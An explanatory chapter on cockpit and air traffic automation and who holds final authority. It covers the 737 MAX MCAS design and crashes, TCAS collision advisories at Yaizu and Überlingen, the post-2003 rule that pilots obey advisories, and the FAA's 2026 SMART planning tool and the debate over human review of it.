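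In the original design, MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 Boeing extended its use to low speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. This limit applied to each activation separately. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with the thumb switches, but if the measured angle of attack was still high five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. Boeing assumed that pilots would trim all the way back each time. If MCAS moved the stabiliser down by two degrees and the pilot restored only one, the aircraft would be two degrees out of trim after two activations, and a faulty sensor could keep triggering MCAS for the whole flight.

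Boeing had also weakened an older override. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column stopped any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to lower the nose while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing disabled this function while MCAS was active. Pilots could still use the thumb switches. They could also flip two cutout switches to remove power from the stabiliser's motor, then move the stabiliser with a hand wheel.

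Neither the flight manual nor the crews' training mentioned MCAS. Congressional investigators quoted in AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* noted that Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of extra simulator sessions. Boeing had intended every MAX to display an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but by mistake the software showed it only to airlines that had bought an optional gauge, about a fifth of them. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, judged that it didn't affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

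### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new sensor read 21 degrees too high, and the installation test did not detect the error. On that evening's flight to Jakarta, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran continuously from take-off. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS began lowering the nose. The crew noticed the stabiliser moving on its own, and the captain used the cutout switches to cut power to the electric trim. When he restored power, the problem came back almost at once, so he cut the power again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, they reported the speed and altitude disagreements and a control-feel warning, but not the stick shaker or their use of the cutout switches.

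A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning with 189 people on board. The stick shaker started again. At 6:22:33 the flaps were fully retracted, and over the next ten seconds the stabiliser moved from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain trimmed back, and the crew extended the flaps again, which stopped MCAS for a time, though they had no way of knowing why. At 6:25:27 they retracted the flaps again. MCAS then activated more than 20 times in about six minutes.

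The captain answered nearly every activation with his thumb switch and kept returning the stabiliser to around 5 or 6 units. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable-airspeed checklist and then read it aloud, which was a sensible response to the alerts but did not address the stabiliser. At 6:30:48 the captain asked him to take over. The captain's corrections had kept the aircraft flyable, but they may also have hidden from the first officer how much trimming it needed.

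Over the following minute, the first officer countered MCAS with presses of one to four seconds, and the stabiliser moved from 5.4 units to 0.3. He pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds of force. By 6:31:46 the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute. The flight data recording ended eight seconds later, and everyone on board died.

### Ethiopian 302

Nine days after the accident, the FAA ordered an addition to the MAX flight manual. According to the NTSB, it described how a false angle-of-attack reading could affect the stabiliser, and instructed pilots to set the cutout switches and leave them set for the rest of the flight. The next crew to face the fault remembered the cutout switches.

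The following sequence of events comes from the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), with times converted to local time. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 with 157 people on board.

| Time | What happened | Stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| 8:38:44 | The left sensor jumps, soon reaching 74.5 degrees against about 15 on the right; the stick shaker starts | 5.6 units |
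| 8:39:23 | The autopilot engages at the third attempt and stays on for about half a minute | Moves to 4.6 |
| 8:40:00 | The flaps are in, and MCAS activates for nine seconds | Moves to 2.1 |
| 8:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for two seconds | Moves to 2.3 |
| 8:40:22 | MCAS activates again, and the captain trims against it for nine seconds | Returns to 2.3 |
| 8:40:38 | The crew set the cutout switches | Stays at 2.3 |
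| 8:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement, with no effect | Stays at 2.3 |
| 8:43:11 | The crew have restored electric power, and trim briefly | 2.3 |
| 8:43:21 | MCAS activates for about five seconds | Moves to 1.0 |
| 8:43:44 | The recordings end | |

The first officer, who had 361 flying hours, had twice suggested using the cutout switches. The switches worked, but they also disabled the pilots' own electric trim while the stabiliser was still far from where the aircraft needed it. Both pilots pulled on the column with an average force of 94 pounds for two and a half minutes to hold the nose up. The US certification rule on control forces, section 25.143, allows 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull and 10 pounds for a long one.

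The first officer tried to trim manually and reported that it wasn't working. The trim wheel is harder to turn at high speed, and the engines were still near take-off power. The aircraft had passed its maximum speed of 340 knots within a minute of the cutout. After restoring the switches, the crew pressed the electric trim twice, but too briefly to correct the trim. MCAS activated again ten seconds later. The nose dropped from half a degree above the horizon to almost eight degrees below it in three and a half seconds. At the end of the recording, the aircraft was flying at 500 knots and pointing more than 40 degrees down.

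The Ethiopian bureau blamed the repeated MCAS commands. The NTSB (2023) objected that the bureau's report paid too little attention to human performance. The objection has some merit, because reducing thrust and trimming for longer before using the cutout switches would both have helped, and restoring the switches went against the FAA's instruction. But the pilots had identified the right switches 38 seconds after MCAS first activated, while the stick shaker was going and their instruments disagreed. By the time they used this override, it left them with an aircraft they could barely hold level.

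### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and rated the hazard "major", a category for failures that reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The rating mattered because FAA guidance would not have accepted a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

According to NTSB, the rating depended on Boeing's assumptions about pilots. Boeing assumed that they would readily recognise an uncommanded movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve any heavy force on the column and would follow the procedures they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft.

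Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser the way MCAS would. But it did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement, so the test pilots had none of the other problems the airline crews faced at the same time, such as the stick shaker and disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes. On the three flights with the fault, the crews responded in three different ways, none of which matched the assumed response.

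Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to the failure in about four seconds, according to AirlineGeeks. The congressional report described by Fortune (2020) found that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had concluded that the result could be "catastrophic". Boeing therefore had direct evidence that its assumption might not hold for this failure, though it was perhaps reasonable for a typical one.

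The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, complained that Boeing and the FAA had both found the certification compliant: "the problem was it was compliant and people died."

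The NTSB asked the FAA to make manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure, and to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots. It noted that a joint FAA-industry study had found the existing methods unsatisfactory in 2002. The NTSB also wanted cockpit systems that direct a crew to the most urgent action when many alerts arrive together, and compared the situation of the two MAX crews with that of the Air France 447 crew.

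### The redesign

A pilot keeps the final decision over automation designed to take only limited actions if the pilot knows the system exists, the system's limits hold when a part fails, and the override works in the time available. All three conditions are necessary. On Qantas 72, the pilots knew about the protection, but a rare fault got past its filter and they had no time to intervene. On the original 737 MAX, one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and the system's limit reset each time it activated. The Lion Air pilots had never heard of MCAS. The Ethiopian Airlines pilots had been warned about the fault, but their override became less effective the longer they waited.

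The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors and shuts itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. It also limits how far it moves the stabiliser so that the pilots can always hold the nose up with the column alone, which gives them time to work out what is wrong.

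Comparing two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which sensor is wrong. This is acceptable for MCAS because the aircraft can fly safely without it. The A330's computers need reliable angle-of-attack data throughout the flight, so they have three sources. Qantas 72 showed that even three sources can fail to protect against bad data.

Every MAX now also has a working alert that warns pilots when sensors disagree. Pilots must train on MCAS, including simulator practice in handling its failures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns*. According to FAA's online document collection, *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, Boeing had to reroute the stabiliser's wiring, and airlines had to test each aircraft's sensors and make a check flight before it carried passengers. A board with members from NASA and the US Air Force,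 none of whom had worked on the original certification, reviewed the changes, according to FAA's *737 MAX Timeline* (2022).

### The 2020 Act

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed by Congress in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can operate flight controls or change the flight path without a command from the crew, including the ways it can fail. The Act also restricts delegation, the practice of letting a manufacturer's own employees check compliance on the FAA's behalf. Before delegating checks on critical design features, the FAA must review and validate the underlying assumptions about human behaviour.

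Some of the Act's requirements have taken years to take effect. A 2024 FAA rule requires large manufacturers to run formal safety management systems and gives them until 2027 to implement them fully. In September 2025, the FAA allowed Boeing to resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for finished MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weekly with FAA inspectors. These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft matches its approved design, so the change did not relax the Act's restriction on approving the design itself.

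The Act also set a deadline of December 2022 for new airliners to have modern crew-alerting systems, which rank warnings by urgency. Congress exempted two more versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, which were going to miss the deadline. In exchange, it required Boeing to give the MAX family another source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stick-shaker warning. Existing aircraft must have both within three years of the MAX 10's certification, which the FAA had not granted by the end of 2025.

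In 2024 the FAA also revised section 25.1309, its general rule on system safety, to state explicitly that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition. The revision alone would not have stopped the original MCAS, because Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as only "major". A manufacturer that assumes pilots will respond quickly can still give a failure a lower rating and produce a weaker design, unless the FAA tests that assumption against how crews behave when several alarms sound at once.

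## Collision warnings that pilots are told to obey

Most cockpit warnings indicate a problem and leave the response to the pilots. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) also selects the response. When another aircraft gets dangerously close, a synthetic voice calls "climb, climb" or "descend, descend", and a display shows how fast to do it. TCAS in its usual form is advisory automation, because it cannot move the controls. But since November 2003, international rules have required pilots to follow these instructions, called resolution advisories, even if a controller has just told them to do the opposite.

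### How TCAS picks a manoeuvre

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that replies automatically when another radio interrogates it. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, typically about once a second. The delay before each reply gives the distance, a directional antenna gives the bearing, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS needs no equipment on the ground, so it keeps working when a controller makes a mistake.

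TCAS then estimates how many seconds remain until the two aircraft are closest. The obvious method is to divide the distance by the closing speed. In one case from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German accident bureau's report on a collision near the town of Überlingen, two airliners were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 0.2 miles per second, which left 36 seconds. But aircraft on nearly parallel paths can drift within a mile of each other while this figure still stands at several minutes. TCAS therefore uses a modified formula:

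time = (r² − d²) ÷ (r × v)

Here r is the distance, v is the closing speed, and d is a fixed margin. For resolution advisories, d is 1.1 nautical miles at normal cruising altitudes. The formula gives about 35 seconds for the two airliners. The result falls to zero as r shrinks towards d, however slowly the aircraft are converging.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS gives a traffic alert ("traffic, traffic") about 48 seconds before closest approach and a resolution advisory at about 35 seconds, provided it also calculates that the aircraft will pass too close vertically. The traffic alert is a cue to look for the other aircraft and get ready, and pilots are not supposed to manoeuvre on it alone. The resolution advisory is always vertical: climb, descend, or keep the vertical speed within a limit. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages so that one crew hears "climb" and the other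 "descend".

The design assumes that the pilot starts the manoeuvre within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. This response moves the aircraft about 700 feet vertically in 35 seconds, and each further second of delay reduces that distance by 25 feet. If the first manoeuvre won't be enough, TCAS can raise the required vertical speed to 2,500 feet per minute.

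### Japan, January 2001

On 31 January 2001, Japan Airlines flight 907, a Boeing 747 with 427 people on board, was climbing away from Tokyo. The same airline's flight 958, a DC-10 carrying 250, was cruising towards Tokyo at 37,000 feet. A trainee controller had cleared the 747 to 39,000 feet without realising that the two paths would cross. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), from the ACAS II Bulletin of the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, reconstructs what the pilots did next.

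At about 15:54, with the aircraft some ten miles apart, the trainee saw the conflict. He meant to tell the DC-10 to descend, but he used the wrong flight number and told the 747 to descend to 35,000 feet. At the same moment, TCAS issued a "climb" advisory in the 747 and a "descend" advisory in the DC-10. Investigators could hear the word "climb" in the background as the 747's pilot read the instruction back.

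The 747's captain stopped climbing at 37,200 feet and began to descend. He could see the DC-10 and judged that descending would take him clear of it, and he believed the controller had taken all the traffic into account. The DC-10's crew had meanwhile cut the power and begun descending, as TCAS advised. Fifteen seconds after the first advisory, their advisory strengthened to "increase descent", and they extended the speed brakes.

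The controllers made things worse. The trainee told the DC-10 to turn, but the message did not get through. According to Japan's Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission, a controller then told flight 957, which did not exist, to descend.

After 31 seconds, the 747's advisory became "increase climb", but its crew continued to descend. At the last moment the 747's crew pushed down harder and the DC-10's pilots pulled up, and the 747 passed under the DC-10 five seconds after the advisory changed. The ACAS II Bulletin gives the vertical gap as 130 feet, though Fullbrook (2002) reported at the time that the aircraft had come within 33 feet of each other. The 747's sudden manoeuvre injured 100 people on board, nine seriously, and threw a drinks cart through the cabin ceiling.

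If the 747 had followed its first advisory, it would have been at 37,800 feet when the aircraft met, roughly 2,000 feet above the DC-10. Both crews had excellent visibility, but the investigators thought it practically impossible at that height and speed to judge another aircraft's motion by eye until that aircraft was very close. They asked ICAO to state explicitly that pilots should comply with resolution advisories. The Aircraft and Railway Accidents Investigation Commission approved its report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the same kind of conflict between instructions had killed 71 people.

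### Überlingen, July 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with nine crew and 60 passengers, most of them schoolchildren. A Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed at right angles near Überlingen, in German airspace that the Zurich control centre managed.

Zurich had two controllers on duty. One went to rest at about 23:15 local time, an unofficial practice that managers had tolerated for years. The other handled the whole airspace alone, with two workstations and two radio frequencies. Technicians were reorganising the system that night, so the radar was running in a fallback mode. Aircraft had to be kept seven miles apart instead of five, and the controller did not realise that the usual conflict warning would not be displayed. At 23:23 the technicians also cut the main telephone lines to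 neighbouring centres, and the backup telephone system had a fault.

The Tupolev's crew first called Zurich at 23:30:11, at 36,000 feet. The Boeing had levelled off at the same altitude 21 seconds earlier, and the aircraft were about 64 miles apart. The controller missed the conflict while he was handling a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, working at the second screen and trying to phone the airport's tower. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own radar and tried eleven times to call him. According to the BFU, he needed to tell the Tupolev's crew to descend by 23:33:49 to keep the aircraft properly separated, but he didn't do so until 23:34:49.

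The Tupolev's pilot in command was an instructor in the right-hand seat, who was handling the radio and supervising the captain flying the plane. In the Boeing, the copilot had just gone to the lavatory.

| Local time | Zurich controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23:34:42 | | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 23:34:49 | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | The instructor orders a descent | |
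| 23:34:56 | Finishes speaking | The aircraft starts down; TCAS advises "climb" | TCAS advises "descend", and the captain complies about two seconds later |
| 23:35:02 | | The captain pulls back, and the descent stops steepening | Descending |
| 23:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | The captain pushes forward again two seconds later | Descending |
| 23:35:10 | | Descending | TCAS advises "increase descent"; the copilot is back |
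| 23:35:12 | Places the other aircraft to the Tupolev's right; it is to the left | The instructor searches the wrong part of the sky | Descending faster |
| 23:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's call while dealing with the Airbus | Descending | The crew report a "TCAS descent" |
| 23:35:24 | | TCAS advises "increase climb" | Descending |
| 23:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

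Another copilot, who had no duties on the flight, sat behind the Tupolev's captain. When the first advisory sounded, he pointed out that it was an instruction to climb. "He is guiding us down," the instructor replied, meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?" The captain briefly pulled on the controls at about this point, but the controller's second call seems to have settled the decision to descend. The copilot objected once more, eight seconds before the collision.

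Either the controller's instruction or TCAS alone would probably have prevented the collision. The BFU found that the instruction, though late, would have been enough if TCAS had not reacted, because the Boeing would have stayed level. If both crews had followed TCAS promptly, the aircraft would have moved apart by well over a thousand feet. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

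The instructor's choice was understandable, because the controller spoke first and sounded urgent, and the aircraft was already starting down when the advisory came. The BFU thought the instructor might also have distrusted TCAS, or not known that the other aircraft would normally receive the opposite advisory. The Tupolev's manual called obeying controllers one of the most important means of avoiding a collision, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres contrary to an advisory. The crew had studied TCAS in class but had never practised with it in a simulator. The BFU also blamed the Swiss air traffic company for its night staffing, and a court later convicted some of the company's managers over it.

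### The rule since 2003

Before the collision, ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS as an aid and left pilots to use their "best judgement and full authority". The procedures did not cover conflicts between an advisory and a controller's instruction. The BFU objected that this wording gave pilots a freedom that TCAS could not accommodate. It accepted in principle that the pilot should have the final decision, but wrote that the pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

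ICAO changed the procedures in November 2003. Pilots must now respond to a resolution advisory immediately, follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. They must tell the controller about the advisory as soon as their workload allows. The controller must then not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew report that the conflict is over. In the meantime, the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others that its manoeuvre affects.

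The rule for controllers already existed in 2002, but it had no effect at Überlingen because the controller never heard about the advisory. The same thing can still happen. In 2011, eight years after the change, a small jet over Switzerland was climbing on a TCAS advisory when a controller told its crew to descend. The crew complied and passed within about 100 feet of an Airbus that was descending on its own advisory. Some countries now send advisories automatically to controllers' screens, as the BFU recommended, but ICAO has no agreed procedure for how controllers should use them.

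### When a pilot may refuse

The main exception is an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or nearby ground take priority over TCAS, which also stops issuing resolution advisories within about 1,000 feet of the ground. A captain with a failed engine may be unable to climb as advised. ICAO also kept the sentence about the pilot's best judgement and full authority, so the revised procedures strictly require pilots to obey advisories but also give them general permission not to. The natural reading is that the captain may decline an advisory for a safety reason, but not because the controller's plan seems better.

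Seeing the other aircraft is a more doubtful reason for not following an advisory. A 2001 FAA circular let crews decline an advisory if they had definitely seen the aircraft that caused it and could keep clear of it. The ACAS II Bulletin tells pilots to follow the advisory even if they think they have the traffic in sight. The Japanese near miss supports the stricter rule, because the 747's captain was looking at the right aircraft and still misjudged its path.

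The wording of US law is more permissive. Under 14 CFR 91.123, pilots in command may not deviate from a clearance without obtaining a new one, except in an emergency or in response to a TCAS resolution advisory. A pilot who deviates under either exception must notify the controller as soon as possible. The captain therefore needn't decide whether the situation is an emergency before following an advisory. The section allows the deviation but doesn't require it. FAA guidance and airline procedures set the expectation that pilots will follow the advisory. The 2001 circular added that a crew that does not respond to an advisory is effectively taking responsibility for the safety of the flight.

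### Changes to the software

TCAS can reverse an advisory, for example from "climb" to "descend", if a crew responds the wrong way. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could do this only if one aircraft had moved more than 100 feet past the other in the new direction. The designers wanted to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots trust the system less. But the Tupolev and the Boeing were descending at almost the same altitude, so they never met this condition. Version 7.1, now compulsory in Europe, can reverse advisories in similar cases.

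Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS largely as a set of rules. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and their partners modelled encounters as sequences of states, each defined by quantities such as the height difference, the vertical speeds and the time left before closest approach. They assigned a very large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to alerts and reversals. A computer then worked backwards from closest approach to calculate the expected penalty for every possible advisory in every state. The system on board the aircraft uses the resulting tables to select the advisory with the lowest expected penalty.

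The model allows for pilots who respond late or not at all, while the older logic largely assumed they would respond on time. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, uses the same kinds of advisories as TCAS, and pilots have the same duty to follow them. The FAA accepts both systems.

### Is the pilot still deciding?

With ordinary TCAS, the aircraft does not respond to a warning until a pilot moves the controls, so the pilot can still prevent the manoeuvre. But procedure leaves the pilot little to decide. The pilot has about five seconds to begin the manoeuvre, and has to fly it accurately and notice the rare case in which it would be unsafe. Engineers and regulators mostly decided whether an aircraft should climb or descend in a given encounter when they settled the logic years earlier.

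The argument for this arrangement is that avoiding a collision depends on both aircraft, and neither crew can see what the other is about to do. Suppose both crews ignored TCAS, and each independently chose the direction it would have assigned them 90% of the time. The aircraft would separate if both crews chose their assigned directions (81% of encounters) or both chose the opposite (1%). In the remaining 18%, both would climb or both would descend. So even good judgement in each cockpit works much less well than an agreed plan, and an arbitrary plan will usually work if both crews follow it.

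A controller could also supply a plan, but it would be based on older information. TCAS recalculates every second, while Zurich's radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, so it did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. A controller also has to reach each crew by voice over a radio channel that somebody else may be using.

One objection to the rule is that TCAS has less information than the people it overrules. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off. In 2006 a business jet with an inactive transponder collided with a Boeing 737 over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the airliner, and neither crew received a warning. A controller may know about such an aircraft, or about a third one that the pilot would move closer to by following the advisory. This drawback has to be weighed against the many encounters in which the controller's mistake set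 off the advisory.

The duty to obey may also discourage pilots from using what they know. In a statement appended to the German report, Russia argued that the Boeing's crew had a "real possibility" of avoiding the collision, because they could hear the controller telling the Tupolev to descend. The Boeing's captain could perhaps have worked out that both aircraft were descending. But he was alone at the controls for the first 14 seconds, and he could not know whether the Tupolev's crew would change their minds. The Tupolev's captain did start to pull back on the controls at one point. If the Boeing had also switched to a climb then, the two aircraft could have climbed into each other.

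The Boeing's crew did what the rule now requires, but they still died. The rule protects a crew much better if the other crew also obeys it, so it matters how often pilots obey.

### How often pilots comply

James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in 2007 on radar recordings of TCAS advisories in the Boston area from 2005 and early 2006. Pilots responded as quickly and strongly as the designers of TCAS had assumed in only 13% of cases. In 63% they moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and in the other 24% they moved in the opposite direction.

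The last figure is alarming because the international ban on opposite manoeuvres was already in force. Kuchar and Drumm thought that some of these pilots had seen the other aircraft and decided they did not need to follow the advisory. If so, the encounters were less dangerous than they appear from the figure, but the 747's captain in Japan did the same thing. The recordings come from one busy area and are now two decades old, so they are weak evidence about pilots today. EUROCONTROL's December 2017 guide to collision avoidance reported that pilots followed advisories inaccurately in about 25% of cases, which is better but still uncomfortable.

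Lack of practice is a likely reason. Short-haul aircraft get a resolution advisory about once every 1,000 flight hours and long-haul aircraft about once every 3,000, so many pilots go more than a year without one. When they do get one, they usually would not have collided even if they had done nothing. A pilot's experience therefore suggests that a late or gentle response is good enough.

### Autopilots that fly the advisory

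Airbus dealt with slow and inaccurate responses by connecting TCAS to the autopilot. Regulators first approved the function on the A380 in 2009, and Airbus has since offered it on other models. If the autopilot is on when a resolution advisory arrives, it stays on and flies the aircraft at the vertical speed TCAS specifies. If the autopilot is off, the flight director shows the pilot how to fly the manoeuvre by hand. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time.

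When the autopilot flies the avoidance manoeuvre, TCAS changes from advisory to limited-action automation. The pilot no longer has to carry out the manoeuvre but can stop it. The aircraft can therefore still manoeuvre if a pilot freezes or is out of the seat, as the Boeing's copilot was. The traffic alert gives the crew about 13 seconds' notice that the autopilot may act, but they learn the direction only when the manoeuvre starts.

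The change also makes a TCAS fault more serious. The BFU noted that an airliner carries only one TCAS computer and could legally fly for up to ten days with it broken. Relying on a single computer is easier to justify when a pilot has to act on its output than when the output moves the aircraft directly, as MCAS showed with its single sensor. The Airbus function is much less dangerous than the original MCAS, because pilots know about it, its manoeuvres are moderate, and it stays off once they disconnect the autopilot. But a pilot who disconnects the autopilot still has to fly the same manoeuvre by hand, unless one of the safety exceptions applies.

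## Automated advice and action in air traffic control

TCAS is a last defence for when the ordinary work of keeping aircraft apart has gone wrong. Controllers on the ground do that work, with far less automation than pilots have. People have predicted highly automated control rooms for decades, yet humans still do most of the work (de Rooij, 2025, *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*). But software is now starting to plan traffic hours ahead, and one European centre wants to let software control simple flights by itself.

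### Who decides in a control room

Air traffic authorities divide the sky into sectors and assign a controller to each. She speaks to the pilots in her sector, issues their clearances, and is responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, usually by at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Many European centres pair her with a planning controller, who agrees with controllers in neighbouring sectors where and at what height each aircraft will cross the boundary. At the boundary, the pilot changes radio frequency and the next controller takes over.

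A controller needs a licence to do this. In the EU and the UK, the licence carries a rating for a type of work, such as en-route control by radar, and an endorsement for the particular sectors she may control. A controller with twenty years' experience in London therefore can't start work on a sector in Maastricht without an endorsement for it. She must also stay medically fit and keep demonstrating her competence.

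A supervisor runs the room for a shift. Supervisors rarely talk to pilots, but they decide how many sectors to open, and can split a busy one between two controllers or merge two quiet ones. Traffic managers plan further ahead. They compare the number of flights due in a place with the number it can handle, and if there are too many, they hold departures on the ground or reroute them. In the United States they work at the larger control facilities and at the FAA's national Command Center in Virginia.

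A traffic manager, a supervisor and a controller may all make decisions that affect the same flight. If forecasters expect thunderstorms at five o'clock, the traffic manager might delay the flight's departure at noon, the supervisor might split the sector at half past four, and the controller might turn the aircraft around a storm cloud at ten past five. A tool that advises the traffic manager affects how many aircraft the controller has to turn and how much time she has for each, although it has no authority over that last turn.

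### From alerts to clearances by text

Control rooms already have several kinds of automated aid, which the table lists roughly in order of how much of the decision they take over.

| Aid | How far ahead | What it provides | What the controller decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term conflict alert | About two minutes | A warning that two aircraft may come too close | Whether the danger is real, and what to do |
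| Conflict prediction | Up to about 20 minutes | Pairs of aircraft whose planned paths conflict | Whether, when and how to act |
| Resolution display | Several minutes | The manoeuvres that would avoid a conflict | Which one to use |
| Arrival manager | Often half an hour or more | A landing order, and the time each aircraft must lose | How to make it lose that time |
| Data link | Not applicable | A way to send a clearance as text | What the clearance contains |

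Short-term conflict alert, like TCAS, is a safety net. It projects each aircraft's recent movement into the near future without accounting for intentions, so it can give false alarms, for example about an aircraft that is about to level off. On the night of the Überlingen collision, the Zurich controller was working without the alert's usual visual warning.

Conflict prediction software uses radar, flight plans and clearances to predict each aircraft's path. It compares the paths in pairs and marks any pair that comes closer than a set limit. It can also mark a path that enters closed airspace. The first European trials, in 1998, went badly, and later versions took years to reach control rooms. The predictions depend on the controller entering each clearance. If she clears an aircraft to climb but doesn't enter the new altitude, the software keeps predicting a path that the aircraft will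 not fly.

Far fewer tools help controllers choose a solution. The Maastricht control centre introduced one, the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display, in 2024. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, trace it to a design that draws the safe and unsafe headings and speeds around the aircraft the controller has selected, so that she sees the whole range of safe choices and picks one herself. Zou and colleagues report that such displays help controllers and are easy to understand, but often don't lead them to the most efficient solution. Algorithms that calculate the best route could save more time, but controllers find them harder to understand and trust.

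An arrival manager leaves the controller less freedom, even though it never specifies a heading. If it gives an aircraft a landing time four minutes later than the aircraft would otherwise arrive, she can slow the aircraft down or send it on a longer path. She can object to the landing order, but she can't change it alone because other controllers are working to the same order.

Data link carries a clearance to the cockpit as text and makes no recommendations of its own. The pilot replies that the crew will comply or cannot. This reduces mishearing and frees the radio, but it is too slow for emergencies. Data link also removes a practical obstacle to automated control, because software that chooses a heading can send it to the pilot directly.

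### SMART

The largest new advisory system is for traffic managers. FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) reports that the agency awarded Air Space Intelligence a contract for two connected systems in June 2026. Flow Management Data and Services will become the Command Center's core technology, and managers will use it to adjust schedules and routes. Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART) works within that system and uses its data to prevent congestion before aircraft depart. Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, puts the cost of the effort at $875 million.

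The FAA began limited use of SMART around Washington on 21 September 2026. *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reports that SMART draws on roughly 200 data streams, which cover staffing levels among controllers as well as the weather, the routes aircraft are flying and the flow of traffic. It looks for places where demand will exceed capacity and recommends schedule and route changes hours or days ahead. The FAA plans to expand it nationwide over several months.

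The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes an advisory "planning layer" that operates beside existing systems and leaves controllers responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The FAA maintains that SMART cannot take control of an aircraft or replace a controller, and that agency staff review every recommendation. The leaders of local control facilities can accept or decline SMART's scheduling suggestions.

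The FAA shares some of the same forecasts with airlines because it wants to agree on routes and departure times with them in advance. An airline that sees congestion coming might move a flight on its own, and the forecast would then have changed the traffic without any FAA employee accepting a recommendation.

On the day SMART started, Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, asked the FAA to suspend it. Belmore (2026) describes his objections in *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*. Beyer said he had learned that day that nobody had consulted controllers about the design or trained them before local airports adopted it. He wanted the FAA to wait at least until it had controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests. He also objected to using AI instead of rebuilding the controller workforce. The FAA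 counts about 11,000 controllers in its towers, the most in a decade.

Beyer mentioned his constituents' unease after a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near the airport in January 2025, killing 67 people. SMART would probably not have prevented that collision, since it plans schedules and traffic flows and does not detect aircraft about to collide. His complaint about training is stronger, because even a tool that only rearranges schedules changes the traffic that controllers receive, and they may need to know why.

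The controllers' union has been calmer. Nick Daniels, president of the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), described SMART as preplanning and added, "Humans will separate airplanes." This addresses the fear that software will take over the controller's job, but not whether people can review its plans properly. That question also concerns the union's members, since NATCA represents traffic management coordinators as well as controllers, according to its US Senate testimony, *Improving Air Traffic Control for the American People*.

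By 2 October the political dispute had cooled a little. Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of Beyer's worries.

### Reviewing a plan that rests on 200 data streams

Suppose SMART recommends holding nine flights to Washington on the ground for 25 minutes, because storms will reduce the number of arrivals the airport can take at five o'clock. A traffic manager has to approve the plan, but she can't review it by redoing the software's work. Looking at each of the 200 data streams for five seconds would take her almost 17 minutes, and she still wouldn't know how the software had combined them.

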